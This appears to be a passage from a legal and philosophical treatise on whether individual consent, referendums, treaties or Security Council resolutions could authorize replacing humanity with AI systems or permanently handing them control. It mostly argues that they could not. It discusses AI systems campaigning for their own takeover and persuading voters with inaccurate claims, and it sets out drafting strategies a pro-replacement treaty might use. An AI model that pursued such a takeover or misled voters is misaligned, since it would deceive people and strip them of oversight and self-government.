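These judgments allow States to permit assisted dying but do not oblige them to, and that has not changed since. In February 2026 the Court rejected a challenge by French applicants to their country's ban. The campaign group Alliance VITA welcomed the decision in a press release titled *The ECHR Has Validated the Current French Law on the End-of-life* (2026), but according to the release, the Court did not regard the applicants as victims of a violation. The decision therefore did not settle whether the ban is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

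*Medmoune v France* (Tan, 2026) describes another ruling from the same month, about a patient who had asked in writing in 2020 for doctors to keep him alive artificially even if he permanently lost consciousness. After an accident in 2022 left him with no detectable brain activity, ten doctors agreed that further treatment would be disproportionate, and they stopped it after the French courts had reviewed the decision. The European Court found no violation, because the doctors had considered his instructions and did not have to treat them as binding. A demand for treatment gives a patient less control than a refusal does, but the case still shows that a document signed years earlier need not decide whether someone lives or dies.

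In Spain, an adult with a serious and incurable illness, or a serious, chronic and disabling condition, may request euthanasia. According to Știrile ProTV's *O tânără din Spania a obținut dreptul la eutanasie*, the patient must apply twice in writing, doctors with no earlier role in the case must assess the request, and a regional committee of experts must approve it. The father of Noelia Castillo, a 25-year-old from Barcelona, argued that her psychiatric condition prevented her from making an informed decision. He lost in the Spanish courts, and in March 2026 the European Court refused to suspend the procedure. After her death, the Spanish Supreme Court ruled that parents may challenge such an approval in court (C. P. S., 2026, *Spanish Supreme Court rules parents can legally appeal against a child's euthanasia*). The dissenting judges called this an intolerable intrusion into personal autonomy.

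### Limits on consent

Courts have been stricter about waivers of some rights that seem less important than life. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), eighteen Roma children from Ostrava complained that the authorities had put them in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. About half of the city's Roma pupils attended these schools, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of other pupils. The Czech government pointed out that the parents had consented. The European Court doubted that they had understood the decision, because they had signed pre-completed forms that did not mention any alternatives. It then held that no one can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination, even with fully informed consent, because such a waiver would be contrary to an important public interest.

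A State may let a woman choose euthanasia but may not rely on her agreement to a segregated school. One explanation is that assisted dying mainly concerns the person who dies, whereas racial segregation creates a public ranking of people that also harms those who never agreed to it. A programme to kill everyone would resemble segregation because it would be a public policy based on the view that human beings ought to be replaced, and people who rejected that view would have to live under the policy too.

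The United Nations Human Rights Committee considered dignity as a limit on consent in *Wackenheim v. France* (2002). Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, earned his living by letting nightclub customers throw him onto an air bed while he wore protective clothing. A French mayor banned the event, and France's highest administrative court upheld the ban because it regarded respect for human dignity as part of public order. Wackenheim replied that having a job was a source of dignity and that the ban had taken his job away. The Committee rejected his discrimination complaint. It found that the ban had an objective justification and applied only to people with dwarfism because only they did this work.

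Wackenheim and the German judges both understood dignity as a reason to let people decide for themselves, while the French court treated it as a standard that people could not lower by agreement, even for themselves. The Committee established only that France was allowed to impose the ban, although its decision is sometimes cited as if it had settled this disagreement. Another State could have let the shows continue. A government that wants to prohibit consensual replacement can therefore cite *Wackenheim* in support, but the decision does not prove that every government has to prohibit it.

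In human trafficking law, whether consent counts depends on how it was obtained. Under the United Nations trafficking protocol of 2000, a victim's consent to exploitation is irrelevant if the trafficker used force, threats or deception, abused power or a position of vulnerability, or paid someone who had control over the victim. A child's consent is irrelevant even if the trafficker did none of these things. A prosecutor who proves that a recruiter lied to a worker does not also have to prove that the worker would have refused if told the truth. By analogy, consent to replacement would not count if a government had obtained it by deception, as with consent to sterilization.

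A German case came close to that of an adult who sincerely asks another person to kill him. In 2001 Armin Meiwes killed a man from Berlin who had answered his online advertisement for someone willing to be killed and eaten. German law has a lesser offence of killing on request, punishable by six months to five years in prison, but it applies only if the victim's earnest request is what led the killer to act. The courts refused to apply it because Meiwes had acted for his own gratification. A court in Kassel convicted him of manslaughter in 2004. The Federal Court of Justice set that judgment aside as too lenient, and in 2006 a court in Frankfurt convicted him of murder and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

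The killer's motive would matter for replacement too, because officials who killed people to make room for AI systems would have had that aim before they asked for consent. Under the German rule, their victims' requests would probably not reduce the offence to killing on request, which is itself a crime.

### Giving up a right for good

John Stuart Mill thought the State should not interfere with adults for their own good, but he made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. In *On Liberty* (1859), he explained that we respect people's choices because we value their freedom, and because a choice is evidence of what a person finds desirable or at least endurable. Someone who becomes a slave by contract gives up every later choice. Enforcing the contract would destroy the freedom that is the reason for respecting the choice, so Mill concluded that a person cannot be "free not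 to be free".

Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery is weaker when applied to assisted suicide, even though death also ends every later choice. A slave who regrets the contract is still alive, and an owner who enforces it overrides what the slave now wants. Nobody has to override the will of a person who died by choice. The argument is more persuasive against a promise to die later, if the person who made it wants to live when the day comes and someone else insists that they keep it.

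In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly distinguished waiving the exercise of a right from giving up the right itself. A landowner who lets a neighbour cross a field today waives the right to keep the neighbour out but can refuse tomorrow, whereas one who sells the field gives up that right. Feinberg thought that the holder of an inalienable right cannot give it up but may still waive its exercise. On this view, the right to life includes control over whether to go on living, so a person who chooses to die is exercising the right and has not lost it.

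Some philosophers reject Feinberg's account because they think people have a duty to preserve their own lives. They see the right to life as like a child's right to schooling, which the child may not decline. Feinberg's account fits the German judgment much better. It is also more favorable to supporters of replacement, but it allows only waivers that people can take back. If a government made everyone sign an irrevocable agreement and carried it out ten years later, it would be relying on a transfer of the right to life, which Feinberg thought impossible.

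Mill's example of slavery applies most directly to transfer of control, because people would survive it and may come to regret it. An adult can let an AI system manage her money, and can even follow its advice on everything, just as she can hire a lawyer or obey a doctor. As long as she can dismiss it, she has waived only the exercise of her right to decide. If everybody agreed that AI systems should govern permanently and ignore all later objections, they would be trying to give up the right itself, both for themselves and for people born afterwards.

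### The unanimity argument

The case for replacement by universal consent has four premises:

1. Every person may validly consent to die at the hands of others.
2. Everyone consents.
3. An act does not wrong a person who has validly consented to it.
4. An act that wrongs nobody is not a crime.

If all four premises are true, killing everybody would not be a crime. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

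Much of the argument's appeal comes from a shorter version of the first premise, that every person may consent to die. This could mean that people may take their own lives, accept help in doing so, or authorize someone else to kill them. The German judgment supports the first two, but killing on request remains an offence. A person who takes the final step can stop at any moment, and going ahead is fresh evidence that they want to die. Someone who relies on another person to do it has to trust that person to notice hesitation and to have no motives of their own.

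Critics reply that the distinction is arbitrary and unfair to people whose disability prevents them from acting alone. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice acquitted a retired nurse who had given her seriously ill husband a fatal injection at his request. The judges treated the death as his suicide because he had remained in control of the whole plan. Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain allow doctors to perform euthanasia, so consent can sometimes make killing lawful. But all three require a serious medical condition or unbearable suffering without a reasonable remedy, and a doctor must assess each patient. The Strasbourg cases do not endorse a general power to kill healthy adults who agree. The first premise is therefore true only under conditions that replacement would not meet.

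The third premise is the most plausible, at least for competent adults whose consent is free and informed. A death also affects the family, but this does not defeat the unanimity argument, because if everyone had agreed, the relatives would have agreed too. Courts do take some account of relatives. In *Koch v. Germany* (2012), the European Court held that a husband's own right to private life was at stake when the authorities refused his wife a lethal drug. In *Mortier*, however, it found that the son's rights did not require Belgium to involve him in his mother's decision.

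The fourth premise fails because many criminal laws protect more than the person directly affected. The Bundesverfassungsgericht made this point about the ban on professional suicide assistance, which it struck down. Parliament had passed the ban because of the danger to people in general, so a customer's consent could not make the service lawful. *D.H.* applies the same idea to discrimination, and genocide law applies it to the survival of a group.

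Supporters of replacement could answer that the German judges struck the law down despite the public interest behind it, because it left people with no realistic way to exercise their right to die. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a public interest always defeats consent. But a ban on mass killing does not prevent an adult from refusing treatment or accepting help with suicide where the law allows it. It rules out only a programme in which some people kill the rest, and the German judgment gives no one a right to that.

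The second premise, that everyone consents, is harder to satisfy than it looks, because each person's decision would depend on what others decide. Suppose nine out of ten neighbours have already agreed. The tenth might agree only because she does not want to be left behind in an empty town, and the nine might have agreed only on condition that everybody did. If she changed her mind, their consent would lapse too. Once the killing had begun, those who remained would have even less reason to go on living, since there would be fewer nurses, farmers and friends. Each of them might consent sincerely, even though the programme itself had removed the alternatives.

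The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that professional suicide assistance might come to seem normal and make old and ill people feel expected to use it, for example in a health system short of money. The State must counteract social influences that make people feel they have to explain why they do not want to die. A government that invited the whole population to consent to replacement would create much stronger pressure of this kind, because everyone who declined would stand in the way of official policy.

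A further difficulty is that people can withdraw their consent. Hungarian law takes this power seriously even though it bans assisted suicide. A terminally ill patient who refuses life-saving treatment must appear before three doctors and repeat the refusal on the third day after they confirm that the decision is informed. The patient can withdraw the refusal at any time and in any form. Supporters of replacement could adopt the same right to withdraw, but then they could not promise in advance that humanity would be replaced.

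A programme to replace humanity could not meet all the conditions from *Mortier*. Someone independent must review each death afterwards, and no human reviewer would be left once the last people had died. AI systems might keep perfect records and examine every case, but they would have a conflict of interest, because the programme would exist for their sake as humanity's successors. Belgium lost on this point because of a much smaller conflict of interest.

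Supporters of replacement might leave out infants and others who cannot consent, and kill only the adults who agreed. This would not replace humanity, and it would wrong the children by killing everyone who looked after them, even if it did not wrong their parents. To include the children, supporters must claim that someone else can consent to death on their behalf.

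## Whether a vote or a government can consent for everyone

Governments decide for people who disagree with them. Someone who voted against a tax still owes it, and parliaments make laws for children who have no vote. Supporters of replacement need a mandate, meaning authority of this kind, because nothing else could cover the objectors and the children.

The power to bind objectors also makes a mandate weaker than individual consent. If a woman's neighbours vote that she should have an operation, the surgeon can cite their decision, but he still lacks her consent.

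Majority rule is usually fair because the losers keep their rights and may win the next vote. Replacement by killing would leave nobody on either side to vote again. The closest precedent is conscription, in which an elected government may order an unwilling soldier into a battle where he will probably die. Conscription differs from replacement by killing, though, because the government's plan succeeds just as well if the soldier survives.

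### The arithmetic of a 99 per cent vote

If every adult in the world voted and 99 per cent approved of replacement, about 58 million adults would not have approved, and about 2.4 billion children would have had no vote. United Nations estimates put the world's population at 8,232 million in mid-2025, according to TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026). Liu's *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (2024) uses the same United Nations projections and gives 2,409 million people under 18.

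| Group | Millions of people |
|---|---|
| World population | 8,232 |
| Children under 18, without a vote | 2,409 |
| Adults | 5,823 |
| Adults who approve (99 per cent) | 5,765 |
| Adults who refuse (1 per cent) | 58 |
| Everyone who has not consented | 2,467 |

The 58 million adults who refused would be about as numerous as the population of Italy. Together with the children, they would make up 30 per cent of humanity. (The total has since grown to about 8.3 billion, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which hardly changes the proportions.)

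The example favours supporters because it assumes full turnout. At 70 per cent turnout, the same 99 per cent result would represent 4,035 million people, or 49 per cent of humanity. A lower voting age would help only a little, since 1,321 million people are under ten.

Children's share of the population also varies by country. TRT Haber reports that it is 12.9 per cent in South Korea and 56.2 per cent in the Central African Republic, where even a unanimous vote of the adults would be the decision of a minority.

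The refusals could also be concentrated in one country. If nine in ten of Türkiye's roughly 65 million adults voted no and every other adult in the world voted yes, the result would still be 99 per cent in favour. The rest of the world would have approved the death of a nation that had clearly refused.

### National law is no excuse

Writing the result of the vote into the constitution would not protect the State, even if officials who carried out the programme were then obeying domestic law. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a State may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, and the Genocide Convention is a treaty.

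The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on State responsibility extended the principle beyond treaties (International Law Commission, 2007). Under Article 3, international law determines whether a State's act is wrongful, even if national law treats it as lawful. Under Article 32, a State cannot use its own law to escape the duty to stop the act and make reparation. If a parliament legalized the programme and abolished the survivors' claims to compensation, the State would still owe it.

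The case of José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, shows how the rule works. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review his conviction and those of other Mexicans, because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. The United States Supreme Court held in 2008 that the judgment did not bind Texas unless Congress passed a law implementing it. Texas executed Medellín that August. The execution was lawful under American law, but the International Court found in 2009 that the United States had breached its obligations.

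Individual officials cannot rely on national law either. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal defined crimes against humanity as crimes whether or not they violated the law of the country where they took place. Article IV of the Genocide Convention requires States to punish offenders "whether they are constitutionally responsible rulers, public officials or private individuals". The drafters included the words "constitutionally responsible" because delegates from constitutional monarchies had pointed out that they could not put a king or queen on trial. The provision still covers rulers who bear responsibility for what the government does, such as a prime minister with a mandate, even if they act within their constitution. Article 27 of the Rome Statute adds that an official position exempts no one, including members of parliament and elected representatives.

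The campaign before the vote could be criminal. Article III of the Genocide Convention makes direct and public incitement to commit genocide an offence even if no genocide follows. A politician who urged voters to approve the killing of a protected group could therefore be guilty before anyone had voted. The politician's guilt is less certain if humanity as a whole is not a protected group, because the Rome Statute has no equivalent offence of inciting crimes against humanity. Ordinary voters would be much harder to prosecute, because one vote among billions contributes almost nothing to the crime and a secret ballot conceals how each person voted.

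### Agreements between leaders

Governments once claimed the power to consent to displacement on their people's behalf. In 1923 Greece and Turkey agreed to a compulsory exchange of populations that covered more than a million people, and neither government asked the families whether they wanted to leave.

The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) rejected this kind of agreement in *Prosecutor v. Mladen Naletilic and Vinko Martinovic* (2003), a case against two commanders who fought on the Bosnian Croat side. In May 1993, Croat forces removed about 400 Muslim civilians, mostly women, children and old people, from the villages of Sovići and Doljani. The judges held that military commanders and other representatives of the warring parties could not consent to a transfer on behalf of the people being moved.

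The tribunal took the same view later that year in the case of Blagoje Simić, the most senior Serb civilian official in the town of Bosanski Šamac. Authorities there had sent non-Serb civilians across the front line in organized exchanges. These seemed more consensual than the removals from Sovići, since the two sides had negotiated them and some people had asked to go. The judges still asked whether each person had freely chosen to leave. The Case Matrix Network reproduces a passage from a judgment on displacement that expressly lists political leaders among those whose agreement cannot make displacement lawful.

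These rulings matter for replacement because displacement is lawful if the person had a genuine choice and agreed to go. If leaders cannot give even that consent on someone's behalf, it is hard to see how they could consent to a killing, which the victim's own consent would not excuse. Likewise, a government cannot consent to a woman's sterilization, though she can consent to it herself.

The tribunal objected that somebody other than the individual had made the decision, and that objection applies equally to an elected government. A defence lawyer could still argue that a democratic government in peacetime is different, because the judges were dealing with armed conflict and most of the leaders in these cases had no electoral mandate from the people they moved.

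### Limits on voters in Switzerland and Germany

Some constitutions already limit what a majority may decide. Switzerland's does, even though Swiss citizens have unusually wide powers to change it. Anyone who collects 100,000 signatures within 18 months can put a constitutional amendment to a national vote, and the amendment passes if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve it. But under Article 139 of the constitution, parliament must declare such an initiative wholly or partly invalid if it breaches "mandatory provisions of international law".

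The rule grew out of a dispute over asylum. In the early 1990s a small right-wing party, the Swiss Democrats, gathered enough signatures for an initiative that would have required the immediate removal of asylum seekers who had entered illegally, with no right of appeal. This would have sent some people back to countries where they faced torture or death. The constitution did not yet mention international law as a limit on initiatives, but parliament invalidated the proposal anyway in 1996, so it never went to a vote. The new constitution of 1999 put the limit into writing.

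The next major dispute was about who defines "mandatory". In 2012 the Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament, submitted an initiative to make the deportation of foreign criminals almost automatic. The text included its own definition of mandatory international law, limited to the bans on torture, genocide, wars of aggression and slavery, and on returning people to a State where they faced death or torture. Parliament struck out the definition in 2015 because it was narrower than international law, and let the rest go to a vote. In February 2016 about 59 per cent of voters rejected the initiative.

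That definition included genocide but not crimes against humanity. If humanity is not a protected group, a proposal to kill everyone might have passed the test, although a proposal to kill every member of one nation would have failed. The Swiss government uses a longer list that includes the core of humanitarian law and the rights that the European Convention on Human Rights does not allow States to suspend even in an emergency. Those rights include protection against arbitrary killing, so an initiative for replacement by killing would be invalid whether or not the killing counted as genocide.

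Switzerland's limit is nevertheless narrow. In 2009 voters approved a ban on building minarets by 57.5 per cent. The government had warned that the ban would conflict with the freedom of religion in human rights treaties, but it did not regard those rules as mandatory, so the vote went ahead. Parliament also decides how the limit applies, and no Swiss court can overturn its decision. If most members of parliament favoured humanity's replacement, they could misread the rule and put the proposal to the people. Switzerland would still be responsible under international law if it carried the proposal out.

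Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, however large the majority. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democracy in which all State authority comes from the people. This limit does not depend on international law, and the Federal Constitutional Court enforces it.

In 2006, the court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that human dignity forbids the State to treat innocent passengers as mere objects in a rescue operation for others, even if the passengers probably have only minutes to live. They also rejected the suggestion that people who board an aircraft consent to its destruction, calling it an unrealistic fiction. A law that sacrificed people to make room for AI systems would have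 a weaker justification, because the airliner law was meant to save other human beings.

Article 20 would also be an obstacle to transferring control. In its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the court held that German institutions may not give up the country's sovereign statehood, for instance by joining a European federal state. Only the German people could do that. Article 146 allows them to adopt a new constitution, and the court left open whether the protections in Article 79(3) would bind them even then. A German supporter of AI government could therefore argue that the people may hand over control by adopting a new constitution, even though parliament may not do so by amendment.

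Most countries have no limit as strict as Germany's, and neither example proves that every majority faces one. But the International Law Commission counts constitutional provisions and national court decisions as evidence of which norms States accept as peremptory. The Swiss limit is useful evidence because it prevents the country's own voters from overriding certain international rules. The Swiss People's Party accepted this limit in principle. Its 2018 initiative to put the constitution above international law made an exception for mandatory rules, and about two-thirds of voters still rejected it.

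### Can a people choose to be governed by AI for good?

Transfer of control is the hardest case for mandates, because nobody has to die and the law gives every people a right to choose how it is governed. Under the shared first article of the two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966, all peoples "freely determine their political status". Supporters of a transfer could invoke this right to justify the vote, but opponents could also invoke it to argue that the vote was void.

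Supporters read self-determination as a right to make choices, including permanent ones. A 1960 General Assembly resolution allowed colonies to reach self-government through independence, free association with another State, or integration into one. A 1970 declaration added "any other political status freely determined by a people". Integration has no built-in right to leave. In 1984 the people of the Cocos Islands voted by a large majority to integrate with Australia, while a United Nations mission observed. Supporters could argue that if a people may give up its separate political existence, it may also accept a government of machines.

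On the opposing reading, the right belongs to a people for as long as the people exists, and no vote can use it up. The Cocos Islanders kept a share in government because they gained the right to vote in Australian elections. Under permanent AI control, nobody would have such a share, and the next generation would have no political status to determine. The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights supports this reading. Article 25 gives citizens a right to vote in genuine periodic elections, and Article 5 forbids anyone to interpret a right in the covenant as permission to destroy the other rights.

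Mill's argument about slavery, applied to a whole people, supports the same view. So does the Commission's conclusion that a State's unilateral promise creates no obligation if it would conflict with a peremptory norm. If permanent AI rule violates self-determination, a government's promise to accept it forever would not bind its people.

The opposing reading seems stronger, although no court has had to choose between them. In all the precedents for a permanent choice, people still govern themselves as part of a larger human community. These precedents show that a people may merge with another, but not that it may leave politics altogether. Still, the phrase "any other political status" is broad, and it comes with no list of statuses that a people may not choose.

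A revocable transfer would avoid most of the problem. In free association, a smaller country leaves some of its affairs to a larger one but remains free to change its status. The Cook Islands have had this arrangement with New Zealand since 1965. A people could delegate much to AI systems on similar terms, and either reading would allow it. But the people would have to be able to end the arrangement in practice. If the same systems ran the police, the courts and the electoral roll, a constitutional right to dismiss them might be impossible to use.

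The right of self-determination belongs to each people separately. A worldwide majority that imposed AI government on Türkiye would violate the Turkish people's right, whatever the majority chose for itself. A worldwide transfer of government to AI would therefore need at least a separate decision by each people, including peoples who are a minority within their State.

A government's consent may not be enough even for its own people. In 1965, while Mauritius was a British colony, its ministers agreed to Britain's plan to detach the Chagos Islands. The International Court of Justice advised in 2019 that the detachment was unlawful. It found that the agreement did not reflect the free and genuine will of the people, partly because the ministers were under British authority. Elected ministers in an independent State have a better claim to speak for their people, but a court would probably examine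 their consent carefully if they depended on the AI systems they were handing power to.

### What would make a mandate free and informed

A large majority is poor evidence of a free vote. In 1969 Indonesia, which already controlled West Papua, had just over a thousand delegates decide the territory's future. They chose unanimously to remain with Indonesia. Indonesia had controlled the selection of delegates and soldiers were present, so few outside observers thought the result showed what Papuans wanted.

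A free vote on transferring control would need, at a minimum, a secret ballot, a campaign in which opponents could speak safely, and an acceptable life for people if the proposal failed. The question would also have to be clear. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada advised that the rest of Canada would have to negotiate Quebec's secession only if a clear majority in Quebec voted for it on a clear question. "Should AI systems replace humanity?" would not be clear, because some voters would take it to mean a new form of government and others mass death.

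Campaigners have already asked for a kind of public mandate on AI. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported the launch on 22 October 2025 of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call to halt work on AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It was organized by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. The full text, published in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement's introduction lists human disempowerment and even extinction among the concerns behind it.

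The statement requires public approval in addition to safety, so a popular but unsafe system would still fail its test. It does not define "strong" or say who counts as the public. The institute published a national poll of Americans at the same time. In the poll, 64 per cent thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the existing, unregulated approach.

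Two of the institute's leaders overstated what these figures show. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but people who reject unregulated development may still want fast development under rules. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that developers had not asked humanity whether their work was acceptable and that the institute had, but the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. A poll in favour of replacement could be overstated in the same way.

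Voters would also need protection from the campaign, in which AI systems could do much of the persuading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, to measure how persuasive AI systems are. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI system or a human without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

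| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. No individual human in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

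These are points on a scale of agreement and do not translate directly into votes. But among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. The proportion of false claims participants read was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

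The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

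These findings do not show that AI could talk humanity into its own replacement. The participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary policies with strangers, and people presumably defend their lives more stubbornly than their views on such policies. Persuasion also does not make a vote unfree, because someone convinced by a good argument has still made a choice. A well-informed AI system could leave voters knowing more than a human campaign would.

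The findings on accuracy are more worrying for a mandate. A voter who feels well informed after a long conversation may have come to believe several false claims, so the electorate's confidence would not show that its decision was informed. The companies that control the systems could also decide which positions their models argue for. In a vote on replacement or transfer of control, the systems would be campaigning for their own takeover, and voters should at least know when they are talking to an AI system.

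Because the effects fade, a campaign that reached people shortly before the vote could win a majority that would no longer exist by the following summer. Requiring a second vote many months later, with no AI campaigning in between, would help guard against this. The safeguard would work well for a revocable delegation, which people could review at regular intervals. A permanent transfer could also wait for a second vote, but if voters changed their minds after that, they would have no lawful way to reverse it.

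## Whether States could authorize replacement by treaty or United Nations decision

Supporters of replacement might seek consent from States instead of voters. Suppose that every State ratifies a treaty authorizing each party to kill the people on its territory so that AI systems can take their place. The treaty also sets a timetable, divides the costs, requires painless methods, promises compensation to relatives and commits every party never to complain about what another party does.

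### The treaty

A treaty authorizing humanity's replacement would be void from the start, because the prohibitions of genocide and crimes against humanity are already peremptory and Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes no exception for a treaty that every State has signed. Orakhelashvili, in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, describes peremptory norms as public policy rules that invalidate conflicting agreements between States, including multilateral ones. His example is a settlement of the war in Ukraine that would give Russia title to the territory it had conquered. Governments might have strong reasons to sign such a settlement, and he expects their legal advisers to dislike a doctrine that limits their options.

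The treaty's harmless articles would be void along with the rest. Treaty law sometimes lets States drop one invalid clause and keep the others, but Conclusion 11 of the International Law Commission rules this out when a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm from the outset. Nobody could claim compensation under the treaty, although the general duty to make reparation would remain. The promise never to complain would also be void, so a State that had signed could still object.

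Lawyers have had few chances to apply the rule because States, as the Commission explains, do not generally conclude treaties of this kind. The examples in its commentary are mostly remarks in passing. In 1963 the Dutch delegate at the United Nations cited the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, as a treaty contrary to international public order. Thirty years later, in *Aloeboetoe v. Suriname*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered an old agreement with the Netherlands in which the Saramaka, a community descended from escaped slaves, had promised to capture other fugitives and return them to slavery. The judges said that if the agreement was a treaty, it was void. A replacement treaty would be an easier case because its declared purpose would be the prohibited act.

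If States had begun to carry out the treaty, Conclusion 12 would also require them to eliminate, "as far as possible", the consequences of acts they performed in reliance on the prohibited provisions, and to bring their relations into line with the norm. The commentary treats the first duty as one of best efforts. States could not bring back the dead, but they could stop the killing, dismantle the facilities and take back any of the victims' property that they had given to AI systems.

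Careful drafters would avoid the word "kill" and might write that the parties "shall facilitate an orderly succession of artificial intelligence to humanity", without specifying the means. Under Conclusion 20, judges must interpret a rule consistently with peremptory norms as far as its wording allows. The Commission cites a 2016 judgment on a trade agreement between the European Union and Morocco. The European Court of Justice read the agreement as excluding Western Sahara, because including it would have disregarded the Sahrawi people's right of self-determination. Judges could likewise read the succession clause as covering only lawful means, such as research or support for people who freely choose to have no children. The treaty might then remain valid, but it would not authorize killing.

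The drafters could also present the treaty as an interpretation of the prohibition of genocide. Its parties would declare that they fully accept the prohibition, and that genocide has never included killing people to make room for successors. The law of treaties gives weight to later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means. States also want to keep some control over how norms are interpreted. According to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 25th meeting* (2022), Argentina's delegate accepted that no State can exempt itself from a peremptory norm by objecting to it, but argued that a State's position on the norm's interpretation and scope must have legal effects.

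An interpretation could help at the edges, for example on whether humanity as a whole is a protected group. It could not remove killing from a definition that begins with killing, and the parties would have to reinterpret murder and extermination as well. At that point they would be derogating from the norms under another name. (If literally every State shared the new reading, supporters could claim that the norm itself had changed, which is a separate argument.)

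### Custom and unilateral promises

A rule of customary international law may develop without a treaty if States behave in a certain way over time and accept that the law permits or requires it. Governments might therefore begin replacement without a treaty, each tolerating what the others did. Under Conclusion 14, however, a customary rule that conflicts with a peremptory norm does not come into existence, even if States meet both conditions. The only exception is a new rule that is itself peremptory.

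A single government can also bind itself by a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If a president promised other States, or the developers of an AI system, that her country would give up its population by a certain date, Conclusion 15 would prevent the promise from creating any obligation. The next president could ignore it without breaking international law. But an order to begin the killing would be part of a breach of that law, and the State would be responsible for it.

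### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council seems a more promising route, because its fifteen members can bind everyone else. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member States agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, their obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. Supporters could argue that a resolution ordering replacement would therefore override the Genocide Convention. (The General Assembly would be less useful to them, since most of its resolutions are only recommendations.)

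Under Conclusion 16, a decision of an international organization creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm, and the International Law Commission states in its commentary that this includes decisions of the Security Council. Article 103 of the UN Charter does not change this, because it gives priority to obligations under the Charter, and a conflicting resolution would create none. Only the conflicting part of the resolution would have no binding effect, whereas a conflicting treaty is void as a whole.

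Elihu Lauterpacht, the son of Hersch Lauterpacht, gave the best-known argument for this limit in 1993, as the judge Bosnia had nominated in its genocide case. Two years earlier, the Council had banned weapons deliveries to all of Yugoslavia. The ban hurt Bosnia's government much more than the Bosnian Serb forces, who had inherited weapons from the Yugoslav army. Bosnia said the ban left it unable to defend its people against genocide.

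Lauterpacht reasoned that Article 103 lets a Security Council resolution prevail over a treaty but not over a peremptory norm, which ranks above both. He thought that merely stating the opposite view, "that a Security Council resolution may even require participation in genocide", showed it to be unacceptable. He was concerned that a resolution that was lawful when the Council adopted it might later make States accessories to genocide, and he thought it could then cease to bind them. He did not suggest that the Council had intended this. He was writing only for himself, and the Court's order did not address the point.

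His reasoning would apply to a resolution that never mentioned replacement. The Council might order every State to let an AI system manage food supplies during a famine. If the system then began to starve people, States could no longer cite the resolution as a reason for obeying the system.

A court first applied the limit in 2005, in the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. A Security Council committee had listed him in 2001 as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union had frozen his assets. The European Court of First Instance held that it could not review the Council's resolutions by the ordinary standards of European law, but could check whether they respected peremptory norms. It found that they did, so Kadi lost. On appeal in 2008, the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze because it violated rights that European law protects, without addressing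 the argument about peremptory norms. Switzerland's highest court had adopted the same limit in 2007, in the case of another listed businessman, Youssef Nada, and also found no violation.

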